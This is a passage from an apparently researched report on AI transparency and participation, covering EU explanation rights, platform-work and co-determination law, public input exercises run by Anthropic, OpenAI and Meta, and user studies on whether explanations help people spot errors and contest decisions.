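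The applicant has more difficulty checking that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt these disclosures as a minimum. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge can therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation, but the applicant may not be able to.

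The right is also limited to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In the benefits case, a caseworker decides on the payment, so the agency could argue that the applicant has no such right. An earlier ruling, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, weakens that argument. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. By analogy, the applicant might have the right if caseworkers confirm nearly every flag, but she would need figures on their decisions to prove that they do.

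### What applies under the AI Act, and what has to wait

Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap, because it also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Anyone harmed by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide, points out that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must answer, not the supplier. The right covers every use that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III, including decisions about public benefits, except critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

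It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law had postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking systems.

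| Duty under the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, or when one reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Not expressly postponed, but uncertain in practice |
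| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as benefits | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The duties now in force mostly concern chatbots and generated media. The law firms Goodwin and Reed Smith set them out for clients in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, respectively. Under these rules, an applicant who uses a welfare agency's chatbot should learn that she is talking to a machine, but she need not be told that a model scored her application in the background.

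*Article 113* of the amended Act lists the postponed rules, and Article 86 is in a different chapter from them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, records 11 changes, and Article 86 is not among them. So the right has formally existed since August. But the rules that define high-risk systems, and those that make suppliers give deployers the information they need, do not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that it has no high-risk system yet, or that its supplier won't give it enough information to explain anything. A court may have to settle the matter. Some public authorities may have even longer. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for their use.

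The EU AI Act will provide for very little participation, even once all its provisions apply. Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but not to consult them. Article 27 will require public bodies to assess how such a system affects fundamental rights, but only a non-binding recital suggests that they involve representatives of the people affected.

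### What platforms must tell workers, and when they must ask

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Under Article 9, a platform must disclose any automated systems it uses to monitor workers or make decisions about them, the data and decisions involved, and the main parameters and how much each counts. It must also give the grounds for decisions such as suspending an account or refusing payment. The information must be written in plain language, on paper or electronically.

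The directive in effect requires different levels of detail for different groups. Workers receive a concise account of the systems that directly affect them by their first working day, and again before changes that affect their working conditions. Workers and authorities can request the full account at any time, and workers' representatives receive it before a system comes into use. A worker can also ask for an explanation of an individual decision and have a person review the decision. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch stress in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

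Article 13 also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. The representatives may call on an expert of their choice if they need one to examine the matter and form an opinion. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate.

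Consultation could improve a disclosure that is accurate but unhelpful. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. If a platform lists "reliability" among its parameters, a rider may not guess that a strike counts against her, but a union representative would probably ask whether strikes count.

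But the platform can listen to the objections and go ahead anyway, so this is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The right to be consulted belongs to employees' representatives, while self-employed people mainly get information. This makes the directive's rule on employment status important for participation. If a platform controls people's work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one platform worker in five is wrongly classed as self-employed.

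If such rules had covered Shipt, the company would have had to reveal that mileage and shopping time affected pay, and roughly how much. Its employees' representatives, if it had any, could have commented before the switch. Workers still could not have recalculated any payment without the formula, and they would have needed to pool their records to find out how many of them were losing money. The directive helps with this by requiring platforms to give workers a private channel to communicate with each other.

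Most EU countries have yet to put any of this into effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. (Simet and Bacciarelli counted three the day before the deadline, without Lithuania.) About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour law. Until a country acts, its couriers generally can't rely on the directive against a private platform.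 The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and it fined Germany in 2025 over a whistle-blower law.

### A veto for German employees

Germany is among the countries slower to turn the directive into national law, and had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Yet German employees have long had a stronger right than the directive provides. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the employees, before introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

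If a warehouse wanted software that scores how fast each employee packs, the works council could refuse until the employer agreed to let employees see their own scores, learn which data went into them, and have a person review a low one. If talks fail, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a decision that replaces the agreement. The council can therefore delay a system but may not be able to block it permanently, which puts its role at the "partnership" level of Arnstein's ladder.

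Works councils can also get expert help to understand what they are agreeing to. Normally, a council must show that it needs an outside expert before the employer has to pay for one. Since June 2021, under section 80, an expert has counted as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI, although the two sides must still agree on the person and the cost. The council therefore no longer has to prove that it needs help with software the employer usually knows far more about.

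The veto applies to AI only where it involves monitoring staff. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer could not see the data. Co-determination also does not cover people outside the workplace. Public-sector staff have their own councils under separate laws. These councils could bargain over software that records how often a caseworker overrules the benefits model, but they would do so on behalf of the caseworker, and the applicant would still have no part in the bargaining.

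### An American proposal for decision subjects

In the United States, Anna Lenhart has proposed a role of this kind for decision subjects. Her Federation of American Scientists memo, *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), uses the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, as its model. During the AIDS epidemic, patients pressed the FDA to consider their experience when it oversaw drug development. The FDA's Patient Representative Program now recruits and trains patients, who contribute to decisions about how to design clinical trials, what to measure in them, how to weigh risks against benefits, and what to put on a product's label.

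Lenhart wants two federal agencies to try something similar with AI systems that affect access to jobs, housing or bail. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, would involve representatives when it buys such systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them when it writes standards. Congress could also include such a programme in future AI laws.

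The timing is the most promising part of the plan, because representatives involved in the purchase could ask for error rates, a right of appeal and notice of new versions before the agency signs a contract. Training would help them judge the answers. Lenhart acknowledges the risk of participation-washing. The FDA comparison doesn't remove that risk, because the FDA still decides whether to approve a drug, and decision subjects in a programme on that model would likewise have no veto.

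### What enforcement has produced

A legal right to an explanation can easily produce a document that helps nobody. Britain's algorithm records reach few of the people they concern. CK's case is worse, because even after losing in court, the company could leave her with information that contradicted its own profile of her. More than five years passed between that defeat and the ruling in Luxembourg, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

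Collective complaints have had more effect. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which handles Uber's European cases, fined the company €824.99 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber broke the law by letting software make such decisions alone and by not telling drivers enough about them. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law.

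Uber has stopped the practices, so the law did change what happened to drivers. It has also appealed, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that three earlier Dutch fines against the company remain unresolved. The size of the fine is little evidence of how good the explanations drivers get now are. Drivers may have gained more from the rule that a person must take part in the decision, because an explanation alone would tell them why they had lost their income without restoring it. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

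Regulators could do more to check whether explanations work. They can easily see whether a company has sent one, but the Court of Justice also requires that the person can understand which of her data the company used. Organisations can test this. The benefits agency could show its letter to twenty applicants who had no part in drafting it, and ask them to name the data behind the flag and say how to object. If only eight could do both, a regulator would have good reason to doubt that the letter meets the standard, even if the agency's lawyers had approved it.

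## What do AI companies let the public decide about transparency?

Since August 2026, companies that run chatbots in the European Union have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The law leaves many other choices to the company, such as how often to repeat this notice, when the chatbot should indicate uncertainty and whether it should show its sources. Large developers have put some of these questions to members of the public since 2023. Several thousand people have taken part, but the companies and their partners set the questions, and the companies decided what to do with the answers.

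### Whom commercial teams consult

Most AI products never go through this kind of public exercise. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them to find out whom ordinary commercial teams talk to. They compared the answers with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Twenty-six of those organisations recommend involving stakeholders partly because it shifts decision-making power towards the people affected, but only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave that reason. The practitioners mostly wanted to understand people's needs, make the product easier to use or meet customers' expectations.

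Fifty-eight per cent of the practitioners had involved typical end users, and 23 per cent had involved outside experts in the field. Twenty-eight per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public, so at least six in seven of the teams with such systems had not. Thirty-two per cent said their system affected people who don't use it themselves, a group that includes most decision subjects, but only 11 per cent had involved them. A company that sells a scoring model to a benefits agency would therefore probably test the screen with caseworkers but not with applicants.

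Teams also tended to consult people late, with a prototype or a usability test. None of the ten interviewees said that users or other affected people had helped choose the system's purpose, which management usually decided. Developers, senior executives and lawyers mostly decided whom to involve.

The sample isn't representative. Three-quarters of the respondents came from an online panel of paid research participants, and most were men in Britain. The recruitment notice also mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and participation may be even rarer across the industry.

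### Why AI labs rarely go further

For *Going public*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people in commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Many of them were already interested in participation, but most could describe little first-hand experience of it. The method they mentioned most often was asking for outside feedback, generally from subject experts rather than members of the public.

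One obstacle to participation was that a company has to spend time and money building relationships before it gets anything back. One interviewee was interested in participation but thought making language models truthful should take priority. Often nobody in the company was clearly responsible for involving the public, and employees who took it on got little recognition. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned. One interviewee thought describing the method might give away intellectual property.

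Consulting the public was harder for general-purpose models. One company brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result. Teams with a specific product got clearer answers.

Some managers also wanted participants to reach a particular conclusion. An interviewee in *Going public* recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and one of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described similar pressure. Two accounts can't show how common this is, but they are a good reason to prefer exercises in which an outside body publishes the full results, because a company that controls publication can withhold findings it dislikes.

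Public criticism may not be enough to change these habits. According to one lab employee, years of bad headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". Many interviewees in *Going public* wanted regulators to step in, and two pointed to how the FDA involves patients in its work on medical devices. Kallina and colleagues suggest a compulsory assessment at the start of each project, in which the company would report how affected people had helped set the project's purpose.

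### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic tried giving the public a larger role. It trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a second model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Anthropic's employees had written the list, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

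*Collective Constitutional AI* describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. About 1,000 American adults used the online platform Polis to vote on possible rules and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with differing opinions, and the researchers kept the statements that enough people in both groups supported. They then merged and reworded these into 75 principles.

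Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's principles beside the company's own 58. Only a few of the public's principles concern transparency. Participants wanted the model to make clear that its responses come from an AI, admit its flaws, encourage people to check other sources, and avoid giving information without high confidence that it is right. Anthropic's list already had a rule that the model should present itself as an AI and not as a human. The participants added the principles about admitting flaws and checking other sources, which no general rule in Anthropic's list covered.

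None of the 75 principles requires the model to explain how it reached an answer. The participants may not have cared about this, or the process may have filtered it out. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it considered technically infeasible or that dealt with product features instead of values. For example, it rejected a statement calling for information from the most up-to-date database. It might also have rejected a request to show sources.

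Anthropic discloses many of the judgement calls it made in running the exercise. For example, it limited participation to people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in pilots. This made the exercise easier to run but excluded people who may need the clearest notice that they are talking to a machine.

Anthropic then trained two small research models, one on each constitution. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias, but no test measured whether it acknowledged its flaws or recommended other sources more often. Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant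 to any of them. For example, a rule about acknowledging flaws can have little effect if none of the training conversations involve the model's flaws.

At the time of the experiment, Claude still used the constitution written by Anthropic's employees. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

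OpenAI began by funding outside experiments, with grants in 2023 to ten teams testing democratic ways to set rules for AI. This is the programme whose assumptions about scale Moats and Ganguly questioned. OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a pilot in which Americans ranked the risks of AI that worried them most, but the pilot did not cover what a model should disclose. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the ranking would inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them.

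OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how the company's models should behave. It compared their views with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour. Participants didn't read the Spec. Each saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

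The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, the part of the study closest to transparency. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matched participants' views, because the ranking model was also trained on data about human preferences.

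Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and a reasoning model did the same in a parallel test. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not show participants the final proposals, so participants could not say whether the company had understood their views.

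OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The collective alignment study influenced the Spec, which is more than many consultations achieve. But its participants had no power to decide what changed, so their role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

### Meta's forums ask about disclosure

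Meta has asked about transparency more directly. In October 2023 it held an online forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in four countries spent a weekend considering the principles that should guide chatbots. They read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They also answered surveys before and after the forum.

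One question was how often a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot. These were the answers after the discussions, leaving out people who didn't know:

| Preferred frequency | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every response | 27% | 12% | 6% | 19% |
| Periodically, such as every few questions | 22% | 35% | 43% | 37% |
| When someone first registers | 43% | 49% | 45% | 39% |
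| Never | 4% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

Chang and colleagues point out that no option won a majority. But more than nine in ten people in every country wanted to be told at some point (the first three rows combined). The discussions mostly changed how often people wanted to be told. Among Americans, support for a reminder with every response fell from 34 to 19 per cent, perhaps because people realised it would be tiresome.

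Participants also considered whether a chatbot should use people's past conversations to improve its service. Between 25 and 38 per cent approved, depending on the country, if people were not informed. Approval rose to between 74 and 84 per cent if they were. Adding a right to see and delete the conversations raised it only slightly, to between 78 and 88 per cent. All three proposals included a promise of "the best user experience", which may have encouraged participants to approve.

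The forum covered 12 topics, including offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots, but not whether a chatbot should explain how it reached an answer. It asked which kinds of source a chatbot should rely on, and participants favoured globally recognised bodies and peer-reviewed science. That question is about behaviour rather than transparency, because a chatbot can use excellent sources without letting anyone check them.

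Chang and colleagues are too confident in describing the results as generalisable to each country's population. The polling firm interviewed more than 16,000 people, of whom about a third were interested in taking part and fewer than a tenth did. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education, but people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may still think differently about them from otherwise similar people who don't.

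Two later forums dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa "consistently favored" options that included transparency and user controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants again prioritized being told when they were dealing with an AI. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them if a person had to approve the final step. The lab's *People Shaping AI* announced another forum for later in 2026, with more companies.

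It is much harder to find out what the forums changed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's governance director said that the company was publishing the results so that others could benefit. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to report more about how it used the results, and Stanford planned calls to update past participants. In March 2026, Meta gave one example of a product change, a tool that automatically detects speech in its virtual worlds, which came out of an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality. Meta reasonably adds that public input can take time to affect its decisions, though a feature that reminds users they are talking to a bot should not take years to build.

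| Exercise | Part that concerned transparency | Reported effect | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A few of 75 principles, such as admitting flaws | A research model, and later one principle on disability in Claude 3 | Anthropic, with its partner moderating the statements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Expressing uncertainty | Some amendments to the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
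| Meta, 2023 | Saying that a chatbot is a bot, and telling people about the use of their data | No specific change to a chatbot named | Meta |
| Meta, 2024 | Transparency about remembered conversations | No specific change to an agent named | Meta |
| Six companies, 2025 | Telling people that they are dealing with an agent | No specific change to an agent named | Each company |

### A label that changed without a forum

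Meta has changed a disclosure in response to feedback from users rather than from a forum. In May 2024 it began to label synthetic posts "Made with AI". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains that the label also appeared on posts with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of their creators. Meta replaced it with "AI info", which covers content either made or edited with AI tools.

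The new label is fairer to a photographer who has used AI to remove a lamp post, but it gives viewers less information about a picture generated entirely by AI. Creators benefit from a mild label even when a clear one would help viewers more, so a company that listens mainly to creators may choose a label that serves viewers badly. A workshop with both groups might have produced separate labels for content edited with AI and content generated entirely by it.

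### A language model for journalists

People can have more influence when they design a product for their own work. In a 2025 project cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues worked with journalists to design a language model that journalists would control. The project revealed tensions between general-purpose models and how journalists work.

A reporter who uses a model to search leaked documents needs to know which page a claim came from, because she has to check it before publication. If journalists controlled the model, they could require it to cite the page and refuse a new version that didn't. They could also decide what to tell readers about the model's part in a story.

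If the journalists built on a company's foundation model, the participatory ceiling would still limit their control, and they could not make the model's account of its own reasoning faithful. Readers would also depend on the journalists' goodwill, much as applicants depend on caseworkers.

### Should companies keep the last word?

Companies have several reasons for keeping these decisions to themselves, the best of which is security. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could allow manipulation on a large scale, a danger that participants could hardly see while they ranked single answers. Some disclosures carry similar risks. For example, if a company published every instruction it gives a model about dangerous requests, it would help people get around them. Other disclosures, such as a chatbot telling users that it is a chatbot, don't make attacks easier.

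Trade secrets justify withholding some details from the public, but not from everyone. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice required the company to show contested material to a regulator or court. A developer could likewise let a small panel of users, bound to secrecy, read confidential documents and say whether the public explanation matches them.

Companies also release new models every few months, whereas public deliberation is slow. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* acknowledges this but asks developers to separate urgent decisions from those that only seem urgent to the people building the system. A rule about when a chatbot identifies itself could stay in place through many releases, so a company would have time to consult people on it.

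AI companies also have users in many countries who want different things. In Meta's 2023 forum, 65 per cent of Brazilians but only 32 per cent of Germans approved of chatbots that used people's online activity to personalise conversations. Once the proposal required the user's permission, majorities in both countries approved, with 83 per cent in Brazil and 58 per cent in Germany. People in different countries may find it easier to agree on what AI systems should tell users than on how the systems should behave, because telling people something often lets each of them choose.

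The companies' case is much stronger for rules about dangerous content than for most disclosures. Critics want organisations to say clearly whether they are asking for advice or sharing authority. The OECD guest post also calls for measures of who makes binding decisions about a system as it changes. A company could start by promising, before a forum meets, either to adopt any disclosure that a large majority supports or to publish its reasons for refusing. The company would still make the final decision, but participants would at least learn what happened to their advice.

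### The campaign for a citizens' track

Some campaigners want public deliberation to take place where governments negotiate about AI, so that it doesn't depend on invitations from companies. *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, from the British campaign group Connected by Data, calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It also calls for local decisions about AI to take account of everyone they affect. Connected by Data runs the campaign for now, and about 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

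The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and then sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. It planned workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit communities could use to run their own assemblies.

A citizens' track would fix one weakness of the company forums, which is that developers choose the subject. People could ask for explanations of a model's decisions, or question whether to use the model at all. But the campaign's stated goals leave open whether governments would have to act on what assemblies recommend, and a United Nations dialogue cannot make a company change its chatbot. An assembly's recommendations would bind developers only if legislators or regulators turned them into rules.

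## Do explanations shaped by participants work better?

If a citizens' assembly asked for clearer explanations and a legislature made companies provide them, somebody would still have to check whether they helped anyone. Unlike the democratic argument for participation, the practical argument depends on the answer, and on what counts as help. A reader may like an explanation, understand the system better because of it, notice a mistake by the system, or get a wrong decision changed. The benefits agency could measure each of these separately.

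| Outcome | A measure for the benefits letter |
|---|---|
| Liking | How highly applicants rate the letter |
| Understanding | How many can say whether steady earnings would have removed the flag |
| Spotting errors | How many notice that a flag rests on a wrong entry |
| Contesting | How many wrong flags the agency withdraws after an objection |

Many of the 79 user studies that Peixoto and colleagues reviewed used questionnaires about how understandable, trustworthy or satisfying people found an explanation. Others recorded people's decisions and errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) summarises several earlier schemes for sorting such measures. They cover satisfaction, mental models and task performance, but none has a category for successful complaints.

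### People can prefer the less useful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had 65 people judge from photographs whether meals exceeded a given share of fat. A simulated AI advised them and was sometimes wrong. For half the meals it listed the ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four meals it classed as similar. Sixty-three per cent of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 per cent trusted it more.

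When the AI's advice was correct, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with the similar meals but only 48 per cent with the ingredients. In one case the AI had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries, which people could see by comparing the pictures. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

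Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62 per cent of them preferred the similar meals. So did eight of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made these people study the explanations more closely. This is a problem for design workshops, where participants discuss drafts at length, and for think-aloud tests like that of the Norwegian sick-leave prototype, because an applicant who opens her letter at home may read it very differently.

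An explanation can satisfy people without telling them anything. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to work out the best age for various imaginary Americans to claim Social Security. During ten practice cases, one group received useful explanations of the right answers, another received empty ones that added no information, and a third received none. Participants then faced ten more cases without help. The first two groups found their explanations equally satisfying, but the group given useful ones made smaller errors in the later cases. Compared with people who had received no explanations, that group earned significantly more bonus money, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

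If the benefits agency only asked applicants how satisfied they were, it might not be able to tell a good letter from an empty one, such as "We selected your application because it met our criteria for selection." A misleading letter might score even higher. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias than when a truthful one revealed it.

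### Feeling informed and being informed

Organisations can now have a language model put a technical chart into words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026) tested this with 128 people and seven charts about models that predicted outcomes such as credit risk and heart attacks. Each person saw every chart both with and without an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained most.

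These improvements were modest but appeared in all seven scenarios. They were in how well people thought they understood, and the researchers did not test whether people had in fact understood. Some of the added text also gave people reasons to trust the system that had little to do with understanding. The explanation of a chart about faulty circuit boards included the fact that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. The researchers had told the model to include such figures where available. Someone who read only those figures could reasonably have trusted the system more.

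Researchers can test understanding directly. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw three image-recognition models that gave identical answers for five pictures but different explanations. They had to choose the model that would be most accurate on new pictures, and only the explanations could help them. For the benefits letter, the agency could ask whether the model would still have flagged the applicant if her earnings had been steady. (It would not.)

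### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

People who understand a model may still fail to notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any differences between groups could only come from how the model was presented.

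In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But for ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model without its formula, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

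Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. In the last experiment, they showed some people a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better in an experiment where they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. So the caseworker in the benefits example might catch more errors if he judged each file before seeing the score, or if the screen flagged odd combinations of entries. A workshop that discussed only the content of the explanation could easily miss both ideas.

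Other experiments have produced mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones. But in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's performance, most of all for those who believed the AI was less accurate, possibly because they read the explanations more critically. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effects of explanations vary and can run counter to objective performance.

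Most of this evidence concerns people who take advice from a model, such as caseworkers. An applicant already knows whether she moved house, so she can spot a wrong entry without judging the model's reasoning, as long as the letter tells her what the register contains. Explanations may therefore help applicants catch mistakes that caseworkers miss, but there is little research on the people these decisions affect. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of what happened to individuals whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system.

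### What it takes to overturn a decision

To get a decision changed, people usually have to show that it was wrong in their own case. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanations, including counterfactuals, don't give them enough to do this. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and the explanation indicates that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for more money. This odd result suggests that the model is inaccurate for people like her, but the bank could accept this and still be right that she would not repay.

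Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by an organisation's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. The first is an incorrect entry, such as a recorded move that never happened, if correcting it would change the result. The second is information the model ignored, such as a recent check that found the applicant's payments correct. The third is a different prediction from an equally well-supported model. An applicant may already have the first two, but would need the agency's help to get the third. The researchers argue that European law already entitles people to some of this evidence.

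Applicants could help considerably here, because they know which records are often wrong and which papers people keep. They might ask for a letter that gives the date of the supposed move and lists the documents that would disprove it. However, Freiesleben and colleagues argue from definitions and examples, and did not test whether people who receive such evidence win more often.

People also need somewhere to take their evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes five kinds of barrier to contesting a decision, only one of which is not knowing the reason. A website may tell a user that it removed her post but offer no way to appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that when a person makes the final decision, those affected also need to know how that person used the model's recommendation. The applicant might disprove the recent move and still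 lose if the caseworker based his decision on something else.

### Are fewer appeals a good sign?

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which AI had assisted with the decision. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, according to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026). Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one.

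The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so people generally leaned towards appealing even with an explanation. Participants were also stating their intentions about an imaginary case, whereas a real appeal takes time and often money, and a real loss would matter more.

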